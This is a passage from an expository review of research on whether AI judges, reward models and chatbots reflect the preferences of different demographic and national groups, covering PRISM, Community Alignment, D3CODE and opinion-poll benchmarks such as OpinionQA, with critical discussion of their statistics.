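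The distinction may not matter much to a developer choosing a chatbot for older customers, because those customers will bring their own questions, but it matters more for checking an AI judge. A judge that applied the same preferences to every conversation would reproduce the 8-point difference in the example from the conversations alone, and would appear to match the preferences of both age groups. To find out whether a judge can follow a real difference in taste, researchers need people from different groups to judge the same responses.

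## Preferences and offence across countries: PRISM, Community Alignment and D3CODE

Three datasets extend these comparisons beyond the United States and Britain. PRISM and Community Alignment record which chatbot responses people prefer, and D3CODE records how offensive people find comments. PRISM's participants asked their own questions, as HUMAINE's did. In D3CODE and part of the Community Alignment project, people from several countries judged the same texts.

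### PRISM's raters and conversations

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) used Prolific in late 2023 to recruit 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Participants first answered a survey about their background, values and views on how an AI should behave. They then held about six conversations with chatbots: two about anything they liked, two about something that reflected their values and two about something controversial in their community.

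In each conversation, participants typed a prompt, read responses from up to four of 21 models and rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The slider recorded a score from 1 to 100, which participants could not see. The conversation then continued with the highest-rated model. The team told the models to stay under 50 words so that length would not sway the ratings. The dataset has 8,011 conversations and 68,371 scored responses, each linked to the rater's profile.

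In the UK and the US, the PRISM team recruited samples of about 300 people matched to the census on age, gender and ethnicity. Elsewhere it ran 33 country studies, with quotas to give each world region a similar number of people. Everyone spoke English, and the sample leans white, Western and educated. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) note in *PLURAL* that more than 65% of participants were white and over 40% came from the US or UK. Only a few countries represent most of PRISM's regions, so a result for "Africa" or "Asia" describes a small part of either.

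### How the choice of raters changes the ranking

Kirk and colleagues ranked the models using 6,669 conversations from 1,246 people who had each completed the same mix of conversation types. They scored each model by the share of time a hypothetical person would spend on it if they kept moving between models, usually to one that beats the current model.

When only Americans' ratings counted, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places from its overall rank. A small Llama model fell seven places among participants from Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven among those from Africa. These are some of the largest moves among 21 models, and any small group will produce a few large moves by chance. Among 100 people drawn at random, the top ten models had fairly similar scores, so small changes in the sample could reorder them.

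Model rankings also varied with the type of conversation. Zephyr 7B, a small open model, ranked high in conversations on controversial subjects but not in those with no set topic, while Anthropic's Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM than in Chatbot Arena votes analysed with the same method. This may be because the Arena has different users, or because its prompts are more often about coding and other practical tasks.

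Kirk and colleagues also simulated what happens when one group chooses a model for everyone. They drew a panel from the US sample, picked the model the panel rated highest on average, and measured how well that model suited the whole sample and particular groups within it. Panels of 10 or 20 people picked a poor model more often than panels of 100. Panels of 100 men made worse choices for the whole sample than mixed panels of the same size.

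Panels of 100 white Americans served the average participant slightly better than mixed panels did, but served non-white participants worse. White people were the majority, so an all-white panel probably identified the majority's favourite more reliably. A developer who looked only at average satisfaction would prefer the all-white panel.

Even the most popular model was people's top choice in only 45% of the opening rounds where it appeared, compared with about 25% if people had chosen at random among four responses.

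### Differences in taste and in topic

As with HUMAINE, a difference between countries may reflect what people prefer or what they chose to talk about. Kirk and colleagues sorted the opening prompts into 22 topics and tested whether gender, age, ethnicity, religion and region of birth predicted which topics people chose. After controlling for conversation type, they found that 11% of the links between these traits and topics were significant at a level where chance would produce about 1%. Older people asked more about elections and travel, for example, and Americans asked about abortion more than people from any other region.

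But people from different backgrounds often asked similar things. In 84% of small clusters of similar prompts, the people who wrote the prompts were at least as demographically mixed as a random sample. In one cluster, seven religious and seven non-religious people all asked whether God exists. Preferences still differed among people who asked the same question. This is PRISM's best evidence of differences in taste, but it is not conclusive because these people did not all see the same responses.

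A standard calculation from demography can separate the two causes. Let w be the share of a country's conversations on a topic and p the share of people there who prefer model A on that topic. The gap between countries 1 and 2 in overall support for A is then

Σ (w₁ − w₂) × (p₁ + p₂)/2 + Σ (p₁ − p₂) × (w₁ + w₂)/2

where each sum runs over all topics. The first sum is the part due to topic and the second is the part due to taste.

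In an invented example, 60% of conversations in country 1 and 40% in country 2 are about politics, and the rest are about cooking. On politics, people prefer A 55% of the time in country 1 and 45% in country 2. On cooking, people in both countries prefer A 40% of the time. Overall support for A is therefore 49% in country 1 and 42% in country 2. Of this seven-point gap, two points come from the difference in topics and five from the difference in taste.

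Kirk and colleagues do not report such a split for PRISM. They gave everyone the same mix of conversation types, which removed differences in how often participants discussed controversial subjects, but not in which controversies participants chose.

### PRISM-X: shared and personal preferences

Two years later, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 of the participants, from 52 countries, to compare four versions of Llama. The first was the standard model. The second had a description of the participant in its prompt. The third had extra training on everyone's pooled PRISM ratings, and the fourth also learned a code for each individual from that person's own ratings. All four responded to the same opening prompt, so a participant's choice of topic could not give one version an easier question.

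Participants preferred both trained versions to the other two, but the personal code added surprisingly little to training on pooled ratings. Much of what a model can learn from PRISM therefore seems to be common to many raters. For instance, both trained versions gave longer, more flattering responses and did more to build a relationship with the user, all of which people preferred.

Topic may also explain part of the result. Kirk and colleagues point out in PRISM-X that a model trained on pooled ratings can learn what people who ask a certain kind of question tend to like, so the prompt may already reveal something about the user's taste. The small benefit from the personal codes doesn't prove that tastes are alike, because the median PRISM participant had supplied only six conversations to learn from, and the third of participants who returned may differ from the rest.

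The team also had GPT-4o simulate each participant. The simulated raters ranked the four versions roughly correctly overall, but predicted individual choices far less accurately than the participants' own repeated judgments did.

### Community Alignment: people and models compared

Ratings can reveal a difference in taste only if the responses differ in a way that people care about. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots' responses vary enough. Their project at Meta surveyed 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and paid a separate group of 3,603 annotators in the same countries to make the 233,319 comparisons in the Community Alignment dataset.

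The survey firm YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample of 3,000 people in each country. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing, and picked one of four responses to each. Professional translators translated the same prompts and responses into the local languages.

For most prompts, the responses varied along one of two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values (religion, family ties, authority) to secular-rational ones (reason, individual choice). The second runs from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression (tolerance, diversity, participation). Two of the four responses represented opposite ends of a dimension, one was balanced, and one was Llama 3.3 70B's default response.

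Zhang and colleagues scored each of a respondent's choices as 0 for a traditional response, 0.5 for a balanced one and 1 for a secular-rational one, then averaged the scores. They did the same for survival and self-expression. Respondents' scores varied widely within every country. 21 models answered the same prompts, and an AI judge based on GPT-4o scored their answers. In English, almost all the models' scores fell in the secular-rational and self-expression corner, which contained only 41% of the human scores.

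The survey probably overstates this contrast. About 14 of each respondent's prompts concerned the two dimensions, or roughly seven each if the split was even. Americans chose Llama's default response 61% of the time, and the main analysis drops those choices, leaving an American with about three choices per dimension. If people picked at random among the other responses, their scores would average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.24. Some of the apparent variety among people is therefore noise, whereas each model's score averages over all the prompts. Dropping the default choices also removes many cases where people were happy with an ordinary chatbot response, so the 41% is probably too low.

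Zhang and colleagues found that the two dimensions did not separate the countries on these everyday prompts, although they separate countries well in the World Values Survey. Most of the variation was between people in the same country. Countries differed more clearly in how often people picked Llama's default response: 61% of the time in the US, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. The default may suit American tastes best, or translation may have made it worse. Careless answering could also have pulled some countries' figures towards the 25% expected from random choice.

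### Negatively correlated sampling

The stronger evidence is about the responses raters choose between. Developers usually build preference datasets by drawing several responses to a prompt independently from one or more models. Zhang and colleagues found that, on average across models, a set of four responses from one model contained at least one traditional response only 15% of the time and at least one survival response 30% of the time.

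Such a dataset would hide even a large national difference. Suppose everyone in one country preferred traditional responses and everyone in another preferred secular ones. Their choices could show this in only 15% of the sets. In the other 85%, people would choose on style or accuracy and might well agree. A judge that always favoured the secular response would then appear to match both countries closely.

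Drawing more responses raises coverage only slowly. If draws are independent, the chance that none of n responses is traditional is at least 0.85^(n/4), so 60% coverage would take at least 23 responses per prompt.

Zhang and colleagues' solution is negatively correlated sampling, in which once one kind of response appears, another of the same kind becomes less likely. They asked a model to write four responses together that "represent diverse values", without saying which values. Coverage of traditional responses rose from 15% to 60%, and coverage of survival responses from 30% to 53%.

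They then tested whether the more varied responses helped models learn a preference. They prepared three sets of responses to PRISM's prompts: independent draws from Llama 3.3 70B, the original responses from PRISM's 21 models, and negatively correlated responses from Llama 3.3 70B. A GPT-4o judge picked the response in each set that best expressed a particular value, and they trained models on these labels. The table shows how often the judge rated a trained model as expressing the value better than the same model before training, where 50% means no change. The figures are for Llama 3.1 8B trained with direct preference optimisation, a common method.

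| Value to learn | Independent, one model | Independent, 21 models | Negatively correlated, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |

Using 21 models instead of one barely helped, because their responses expressed similar values. Negatively correlated responses from a single model worked much better. The gains were smaller with some other methods, such as putting ten examples in the prompt.

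This experiment used no human preferences. The same judge labelled the training data and scored the results, so the trained models may partly have learned its quirks. On 120 comparisons labelled by hand, the judge was right 86% of the time on the traditional dimension and 78% on the survival dimension. All three conditions used the same judge, so its errors are unlikely to explain the whole difference between conditions.

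The Community Alignment dataset uses this approach. In the first turn of each conversation, annotators chose among three negatively correlated responses and one default response. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same set of responses, whereas in PRISM only one person rated each prompt.

### D3CODE: offence in 21 countries

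For D3CODE, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) had 4,309 people in 21 countries rate the offensiveness of 4,554 English-language comments from Jigsaw's toxicity datasets on a five-point scale. The team grouped the countries into eight regions, and at least three people from each region rated every comment, so differences in topic cannot explain differences in ratings between regions.

*Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023) had already presented the main analysis of these ratings. With the lowest point on the scale counted as 0, average ratings were highest in the Arab countries (1.19) and Latin America (1.13) and lowest in Oceania and the "Sinosphere", which includes China (both 0.80). Differences were statistically significant for 25 of the 28 pairs of regions, but not for North America and Western Europe. Half the raters received a definition of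 extremely offensive language, which narrowed the regional differences but did not remove them.

Chinese raters were unusually lenient, with an average below 0.6. This may partly reflect who took part, since more than two thirds of them were aged 30 to 50, a larger share than in any other country. The regional differences remained when the team left China out.

These differences are small compared with those between individual raters, which accounted for 39.5% of the variance in ratings. Country accounted for 2.9% and region for 0.7%. The highest and lowest regional averages were less than a third of a standard deviation apart. Raters from the same region agreed with each other only slightly more than with raters from other regions. The table gives chance-corrected agreement and the same ratio as in GRASP, where 1 means region makes no difference.

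| Region | Agreement within the region | Agreement with other regions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.14 | 0.10 | 1.36 |
| North America | 0.14 | 0.11 | 1.31 |
| Western Europe | 0.14 | 0.11 | 1.22 |
| Arab culture | 0.13 | 0.11 | 1.17 |
| Latin America | 0.13 | 0.11 | 1.15 |
| Oceania | 0.12 | 0.10 | 1.15 |
| Indian cultural sphere | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.04 |
| Sinosphere | 0.09 | 0.09 | 1.00 |

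(The ratios come from unrounded figures.)

Agreement was low everywhere, partly because the team had chosen half the comments for being divisive in Jigsaw's original data. Regions disagreed most about comments that mention a religion, gender identity or sexual orientation. One comment complained about transgender athletes and blamed feminism. Most raters in four regions, including North America and the Arab countries, found it offensive, and most in the other four did not. But with perhaps three raters per region, such a split would often arise by chance even if people in every region were evenly divided.

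### Which moral values predicted the labels

After rating the comments, participants filled in a questionnaire that measures six moral values: care, equality, proportionality (rewarding people according to merit), authority, loyalty and purity. Two of these, care and purity, helped to explain the differences between regions. Care is concern about physical and emotional harm to others, and purity is concern about bodily and spiritual contamination.

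Individuals who scored one point above their country's average on care rated comments 0.14 points more offensive, and the figure for purity was 0.05. A country's average scores had no significant effect, but with only 21 countries the study could easily have missed an effect. The estimate for a country's average care score was larger than the individual-level estimate, at 0.27, but much less certain.

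Some of this may reflect how people use rating scales. A group of participants, most of them from the Indian cultural sphere, Sub-Saharan Africa and the Arab countries, agreed strongly with the statements about all six values. People who tend to choose high numbers would score high on care and also rate comments as more offensive, whatever their morals.

Language may matter too. All raters reported good English, yet those in North America, Oceania and Western Europe said they did not understand a comment about 6% of the time, compared with 2% to 4% elsewhere. Raters elsewhere seem unlikely to have understood English slang better than Americans and Australians did, so they may have been less willing to admit confusion and guessed instead, which would add noise to their labels.

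### Testing a judge beyond American raters

Datasets like PRISM, Community Alignment and D3CODE can show whether a judge or reward model that works for Americans also works for people elsewhere.

1. Compute the judge's agreement with raters in each country separately, using the same texts and the same number of raters per country.
2. Compare each figure with how well that country's raters agree among themselves. A judge whose agreement was 0.12 in both North America and the Sinosphere would fall short of North Americans' agreement with each other (0.14) but exceed the Sinosphere's (0.09).
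3. Train one version of the judge on every country and another on every country but one, with equal amounts of data, and test both on new raters from the country left out.

The third step measures what a judge loses by never having seen a country's labels. With A for agreement with raters in country c, the loss is

A(c, trained on all countries) − A(c, trained on all except c)

A loss near zero means other countries' labels were a good enough substitute. Training a third version on American labels alone would show whether variety among the other countries helps. Researchers can usually take only the first two steps with a commercial AI judge, because they cannot choose whose labels it learned from.

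D3CODE suits all three steps, at least by region. Community Alignment can support the second step through the prompts that at least ten people judged, but PRISM cannot because each prompt has only one rater.

Davani and colleagues tested Perspective API, the toxicity detector that Sap and colleagues had tested on American raters. They correlated its scores with the majority label in each region. The correlation was strongest in Latin America and the Arab countries and weakest in Oceania and the Sinosphere, so Perspective did not favour North Americans. The team suggests that crowdworkers in poorer countries may have supplied much of Perspective's training data.

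They did not take the second step, but in the agreement figures above, raters in the Sinosphere agreed with each other least, so a weak match there is unsurprising. Low agreement explains the result less well for Oceania, whose raters agreed about as much as those in most other regions. Other researchers have compared AI judges with separate American and Chinese pools of raters, or scored reward models on PRISM's ratings.

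### Country-specific reward models

*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) trained reward models on PRISM ratings from seven countries, one country at a time. Training started from two general reward models, an older one from OpenAssistant and the newer, larger Tülu 3. The table shows how often each model gave the higher score to the response that a country's raters preferred. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

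| Country | OpenAssistant, general | OpenAssistant, country data | OpenAssistant, new method | Tülu 3, general | Tülu 3, country data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | 54.5% | 60.0% | 59.9% | 63.6% | 63.6% |
| South Africa | 64.1% | 61.8% | 64.2% | 63.4% | 61.5% |
| New Zealand | 56.6% | 62.6% | 62.3% | 61.6% | 65.7% |
| Australia | 59.6% | 59.9% | 60.3% | 66.2% | 65.0% |
| Mexico | 51.6% | 60.9% | 63.4% | 51.6% | 52.2% |
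| Israel | 63.0% | 66.0% | 67.8% | 62.7% | 62.5% |
| Canada | 60.4% | 63.6% | 66.1% | 68.8% | 69.6% |
| Average | 58.6% | 62.1% | 63.4% | 62.6% | 62.9% |

The "new method" concentrates on pairs of responses where the general reward model disagrees with a country's raters, since the other pairs contain little that is distinctive. It also gives less weight to strong disagreements, which may be mistakes or extreme views. If the general model scores the rater's preferred response r₊ and the rejected one r₋, the weight of the pair is

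min(e^((r₊ − r₋)/β), 1)

where β controls how quickly the weight falls. With β at 1, a pair that the general model gets wrong by one point has a weight of 0.37, and one that it gets wrong by three points has a weight of 0.05. The weighting is essential. When Oh and colleagues trained the OpenAssistant model only on disagreements and weighted them equally, its average accuracy fell to 46.9%, worse than guessing.

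Country data raised the older model's accuracy by 3.6 points on average but the newer model's by only 0.3. Some of the older model's gain may therefore have come from adapting to PRISM's short responses and controversial topics, which it could have learned from any country's ratings. Testing the Chilean model on Mexican raters would help settle this, but the table reports each country-specific model's accuracy only for raters from its own country.

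The differences between countries are also uncertain. Oh and colleagues included only countries with more than 20 participants and reserved 15% of each country's participants for testing, so a country with 40 would have six test participants. Even 1,000 independent comparisons would leave a standard error of about 1.5 points. The researchers excluded the US and UK because they considered them representative of majority opinion, so the results don't show whether the general models suit Americans better than Mexicans.

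PLURAL replaces chatbot ratings with survey answers. Agarwal and colleagues used language models to turn the answers of 2,000 people in 20 countries into about 500,000 artificial preference pairs, then trained a separate chatbot for each of five of the countries. They asked people in three of these five countries which of two responses was more typical of national values. Evaluators chose the country-specific model over the original Llama 72% of the time in India, 71% in Japan and 58% in Brazil, where the result was not statistically significant. They chose it over a model trained on their own country's part of Community Alignment 62% of the time in India and 52% in Brazil.

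These results are for chatbots, and the evaluators judged what was typical, which may differ from what they preferred. The five trained models also preserved only about 18% of the variation between the countries they were meant to represent. Much of the training apparently moved all five models in the same direction, so Indian evaluators might have rated the Japanese model nearly as highly as the Indian one, but the reported comparisons do not include that pairing.

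None of these studies left a country out of training and then tested a judge or reward model on its raters. The small benefit of personal codes in PRISM-X and the small share of variance due to country in D3CODE suggest that the average loss from leaving a country out would be modest. The loss could be larger on comments about religion, gender identity or sexual orientation, where D3CODE's regions disagreed most, so a held-out-country test should report results for these topics separately.

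## Opinion polls as a test of language models and reward models

Comparing a judge with many groups requires people from every group to label the same texts, which is expensive. Pollsters already ask thousands of people from every group the same questions, so some researchers put poll questions to language models and compare their answers with each group's. This covers far more groups than DICES or HUMAINE. But a model whose poll answers resemble a group's may not match that group's labels when it works as a judge.

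### From probabilities to a group match

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, built OpinionQA, a dataset of 1,498 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as guns, privacy and family life. The questions come from 15 polls that the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, ran between 2017 and 2021. Pew records respondents' traits, such as age, income, religion and politics, so the team could calculate separate answer distributions for 60 US groups defined by those traits.

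The team gave the model each question with lettered options. Language models write by assigning a probability to every possible next word, so the team read off the probability of each letter. Suppose A gets 0.30, B 0.15 and C 0.05, and other words share the remaining 0.50. Dividing by the total for the three letters gives 60%, 30% and 10%. The team compared this distribution with each group's answers by averaging the similarity score s over all questions. They left out refusals and placed a final option such as "neither" at the midpoint of the scale.

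### Models before and after human feedback

Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, all long since replaced. Each of the 60 groups was closer to the US public in its opinions than any model was. Most models were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change.

The base models best matched people who were moderate, Protestant or Catholic, and had low incomes. OpenAI's models trained with human feedback best matched people who were liberal, well educated, and had high incomes. The table shows scores for one model of each kind.

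| Group | davinci (base model) | text-davinci-003 (human feedback) |
|---|---|---|
| Income below $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |

The order of the income groups reversed, but the gap between them was only about 0.02 in both models. The overall fall was much larger, at 0.05 to 0.11 for the groups in the table. It happened largely because text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer, and no large group of people is that united. For example, its approval rating for Joe Biden was over 99%, while among liberals approval was the most common answer but not as close to unanimous.

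Such certainty greatly lowers the similarity score. Suppose 60% of a group answers "yes" to a question and 40% answers "no". A model that puts 99% on "yes" agrees with the majority but scores only 0.61, while a model that puts 50% on each answer, and so expresses no view, scores 0.90.

Santurkar and colleagues point out that the groups OpenAI's later models matched resemble the contractors who labelled data for InstructGPT. They do not claim that the contractors caused the match, because OpenAI has not published the data or the workforce behind its commercial models. AI21's model trained with human feedback matched much the same groups as the base models, so such training does not always produce the shift. The groups matched also varied by subject, and even text-davinci-003 matched conservatives best on religion.

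Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, extended the method to other countries with GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 questions from Pew's international polls and the World Values Survey. They tested one Anthropic model, which was trained on human feedback mainly from North Americans. Its answers were closest to those of people in the US, Canada, Australia and parts of Europe and South America. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not bring its answers closer to those of people who speak these languages. Asking the model how someone from a particular country would respond brought its answers closer to that country's, but they sometimes reflected stereotypes. For Russia, the model gave a 73.9% probability to the answer that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable,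 which only about 31% of Russians chose.

### Seven reward models

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, applied the method to seven open reward models, mostly in 2024. Reward models give no next-word probabilities, so Elle presented each question once per option, with that option as the answer, and recorded the reward. A function called the softmax turns the rewards r into a distribution:

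P(option i) = e^(r_i) / Σ e^(r_j)

where the sum runs over all the options. Rewards of 2, 1, 0 and −1, for example, become 64%, 24%, 9% and 3%. With two options, this is the formula that developers use to train reward models on pairwise preferences.

On PRISM, the average match with all respondents ranged from 0.732 for a model called Beaver to 0.930 for OpenAssistant's Pythia 7B, which is about the same size. The choice of reward model affected the score much more than the choice of demographic group did. (These scores use a distance that ignores the order of the options, so they are not comparable with the OpinionQA scores above.)

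Evenly spread probabilities also score well, so a score of 0.930 does not mean that the reward model picks people's favourite response 93% of the time. In Oh and colleagues' tests, the OpenAssistant model chose the preferred response in only 58.6% of PRISM pairs.

The ranking of the groups was more stable across models. Elle ranked the OpinionQA groups by how well each reward model matched them, then compared the rankings for every pair of models. The mean rank correlation was 0.67, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The rankings were most similar for income groups (0.91), political parties (0.83) and age groups (0.80). They were much less similar for education (0.42) and race (0.30), and almost unrelated for citizenship (0.05). On PRISM, the correlations within each trait ranged from 0.08 to 0.66.

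Elle reports that the reward models best matched people from the American South with less formal education. People with incomes below $30,000 also ranked high, while people at the political extremes and members of some religious groups ranked low. The finding about education is among the less certain because the models' rankings of education groups agreed only moderately with one another.

### Why the 2023 and 2025 results differ

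Elle found that reward models match people with lower incomes and less education, as the 2023 base models did. At first sight, this contradicts the earlier shift towards liberal, educated and wealthy people in OpenAI's models with human feedback. Reward models are trained on preference data, so one might expect them to resemble those models.

The raters are an unlikely explanation. Three of the seven reward models came from OpenAssistant, whose contributors were mostly young men who volunteered online. A fourth, Starling, learned from AI feedback. Neither source seems likely to favour the views of less educated Southerners.

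*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) offers a simpler explanation for the base models' answers. The researchers asked 43 language models 25 questions from a US census survey. The answers depended heavily on the order and labels of the options, and many models favoured whichever option was labelled A. Averaged over different orders, the base models' probabilities were nearly the same for every option, whatever the question. For example, most Americans answer "no" when asked if they have given birth in the past year, but the base models were split almost evenly.

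A model with evenly spread answers will appear closest to whichever group is most evenly divided. In Pew's polls, the most evenly divided groups by income, ideology and religion were the lowest earners, moderates, and Protestants and Catholics. The 2023 base models matched these groups best. People over 65 and widowed people were the least evenly divided in their categories, and every model matched them poorly. Santurkar and colleagues checked that their results held when they shuffled the answer options, but shuffling removes only a preference for certain letters, so the remaining match could reflect either shared opinions or evenly spread answers.

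Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same pattern in the surveys behind GlobalOpinionQA. They suspect the shift after human feedback was also an artefact of the order and labels of the answer options, but the shuffling check is some evidence against that.

Elle's rankings could have a similar cause. If a reward model gives all the options similar rewards, the softmax produces a nearly even distribution. Suppose several reward models put either 55% or 45% on "yes" for each question, at random. A group that splits 55–45 will get an average score of 0.95, and a group that splits 80–20 will get 0.70. All the models will rank the first group above the second, even though their answers are unrelated. A rank correlation of 0.67 is therefore weaker evidence of shared opinions than it seems.

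This explanation fits the high rank of people on low incomes and the low rank of people at the political extremes. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues do not say whether Southerners or less educated people are unusually divided, so the explanation is only plausible for those groups. It would also explain why text-davinci-003 looked so different. That model was almost always certain of one answer, so an evenly divided group had no advantage, and the match depended on which answer the model chose.

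### The scale of the rewards

Multiplying all of a reward model's scores by five would change the softmax distribution but not which answer scores highest. In an invented example, 55% of group A and 90% of group B answer "yes".

| | Lead of "yes" over "no" | Model's share for "yes" | Similarity with group A | Similarity with group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | 0.5 | 62% | 0.93 | 0.72 |
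| Rewards times five | 2.5 | 92% | 0.63 | 0.98 |

The same preferences match group A better on one scale and group B better on the other. Elle argues that absolute scores matter less than rankings because preference training depends on which response ranks higher. That may justify looking at how a model ranks answers, but the ranking of groups is calculated after the softmax, so it depends on the scale.

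The scale of the rewards has some meaning because the standard training formula ties the gap between two responses' rewards to how often raters should prefer one to the other. But nothing ties that gap to how divided Americans are over gun laws. A researcher could reduce this problem by fitting one scale factor per model on a separate set of questions, or by checking only whether the option with the highest reward is also the group's most common answer. With either method, it would help to report the score of a model that gives every option the same reward as a baseline.

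### Testing more than single-question averages

A model could score perfectly on each question separately and still miss that the groups who favour one policy tend to oppose another. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) therefore also tests whether a model's answers to different questions correlate as people's answers do. It uses 193 questions from the World Values Survey and ten groups, such as Germans, women and conservatives.

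One study compared two ways of simulating a group with Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, either by describing the group in the prompt or by training a separate version on Reddit posts by the group's members. The trained versions came closer to people's answers on single questions. The study also calculated, for every pair of questions, whether the groups that scored high on one also scored high on the other, then correlated the results for simulated groups with those for people. The prompted versions did slightly better on this measure, with a correlation of 0.16 against 0.09, but both methods did very badly, given that two random halves of the human data correlated at 0.999. The test covered only ten overlapping groups and one small model, so it can't show how much the two methods differ in general.

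da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026), in *Population Fidelity*, included newer models, among them OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. They divided respondents from five countries into up to 687 narrow groups by country, survey year, sex, age, education, employment and marital status, and had the models answer four questions as members of each group. They scored the results in three ways:

- Accuracy is the average similarity between the simulated and real answers of each group.
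- Adaptability compares how far apart the simulated groups are with how far apart the real ones are.
- Structure is the rank correlation between the simulated and real distances for every pair of groups. It is high when the groups that differ most in the survey also differ most in the simulation.

Across 164 combinations of model version, question and method, median accuracy was 0.83 but median structure was only 0.06. A baseline that ignored demographics and gave every group the average answer had an accuracy of 0.85 to 0.92, depending on the question, and equalled or beat the models in 157 of the 164 combinations. A similarity of 0.83 with a group therefore does not establish that a model has captured anything about that group. Many of the real groups are probably small enough for chance to distort the distances between them, which would lower structure even for a good model.

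Averages can hide errors in newer models too. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), a Claude model simulated American voters from their demographic details. Its estimates of the Democratic vote share were off by at most 3.1 percentage points for the whole electorate, but by up to 10.8 points for large groups. Its most consistent error was exaggerating real differences by gender and education.

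### Written answers and direct forecasts

People usually talk to chatbots in sentences, and Santurkar and colleagues acknowledge that a model's multiple-choice answers may not predict what it writes. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) had models answer 59 of Pew's economic questions in their own words, as participants in an interview. An AI judge then sorted the replies into Pew's answer categories, and its choices agreed with an expert's at a kappa of 0.66. They also asked the models to forecast directly what percentage of people would choose each answer.

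The table shows the average error for the general public and six groups, measured as the share of answers that would have to change to match the survey. Giving every option an equal share produces an error of 0.271.

| Model | Written answers | Direct forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, base | 0.263 | 0.236 |
| Qwen3 14B, instruction-tuned | 0.458 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 32B, base | 0.274 | 0.223 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, instruction-tuned | 0.427 | 0.185 |
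| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 0.142 |

The instruction-tuned models were better at forecasting opinions than at reproducing their variety. Their written answers were too similar, and they exaggerated the differences between groups about twofold. The base models' written answers were hardly better on this measure than assuming equal shares for every answer option, but they reproduced fairly well which groups differed most (correlations of 0.61 to 0.75). This suggests that base models capture more about groups than the probabilities they assigned to answer letters had shown.

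Tests of more recent models show a similar split. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 forecast survey results for demographic groups. They scored 79% to 83% on the direction of 382 differences between groups, with a forecast of no difference counted as half right. A statistical model based on demographics scored 77%.

In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), by contrast, six models, including GPT-6-sol, answered questions as 640 invented people. On average, the share of invented people taking a given side differed from the share in the real population by 23 to 31 percentage points. On one environmental question with nine options, real respondents chose 36 different pairs of answers, while GPT-6-sol chose only 19. Current models can still produce too narrow a range of views when they answer as individuals, even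 if other models of the same generation forecast group differences well. The two studies used different models and surveys, so they do not show how well any one model does both tasks.

### Holding an opinion and judging a text

A teacher who supports gun control can give a high mark to a well-argued essay against it. An AI judge instructed to reward accuracy and clarity might likewise choose one side in a poll without favouring essays on that side. Conversely, a judge could decline to take sides in a poll but consistently prefer one group's writing style.

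Reward models learn from comparisons between full responses, but OpinionQA has them score bare phrases such as "A very good thing". The reward may reflect whether such a short reply sounds helpful as much as whether the reward model has learned to favour the opinion. Elle varied the layout of one question and found no significant change in how the reward models ranked the answers, but that test doesn't show whether the shortness of the replies affects their scores.

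Elle's tests of stereotypes suggest that a reward model's poll results predict its other judgments poorly. The reward models ranked demographic groups in similar orders on OpinionQA but treated stereotypes very differently. On BBQ, whose questions offer a stereotyped answer, a contrary one and "unknown", Beaver never chose "unknown", while OpenAssistant's Pythia 1B tended to choose it. A single model's results could also differ between stereotype tests. UltraRM was among the most accurate on BBQ but consistently preferred stereotyped sentences on StereoSet, which asks for the best continuation of a short text.

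A more direct test would use pairs of essays that argue opposite sides of a poll question and are equally long and well written. The judge would first answer the poll question, then compare each pair in both orders. If it put 90% on one side in the poll but chose that side's essay only half the time, its poll answer would be a poor guide to how it judges essays. If it usually chose that side's essay, the next step would be to have people from different groups compare the same essays, since a group's poll answers don't show how its members would judge them.

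## Studies that disagree on whether AI judges favour a demographic group

Poll answers are a poor guide to how a judge labels texts, so other researchers compare judges' labels directly with those of different demographic groups. In *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025) found no group that AI judges consistently favoured, and concluded that under-representation of particular groups is not a substantial concern. Occhipinti and colleagues found that judges match white, college-educated raters best, and warned against treating a judge as an average annotator. The two studies share most of their data, and their results on that data differ much less than their conclusions do.

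### The same comments and emails, analysed twice

Both teams used POPQUORN, a 2023 dataset designed to show how raters' backgrounds affect their labels. Americans rated the offensiveness of about 1,500 Reddit comments and the politeness of about 3,700 work emails on scales from 1 to 5.

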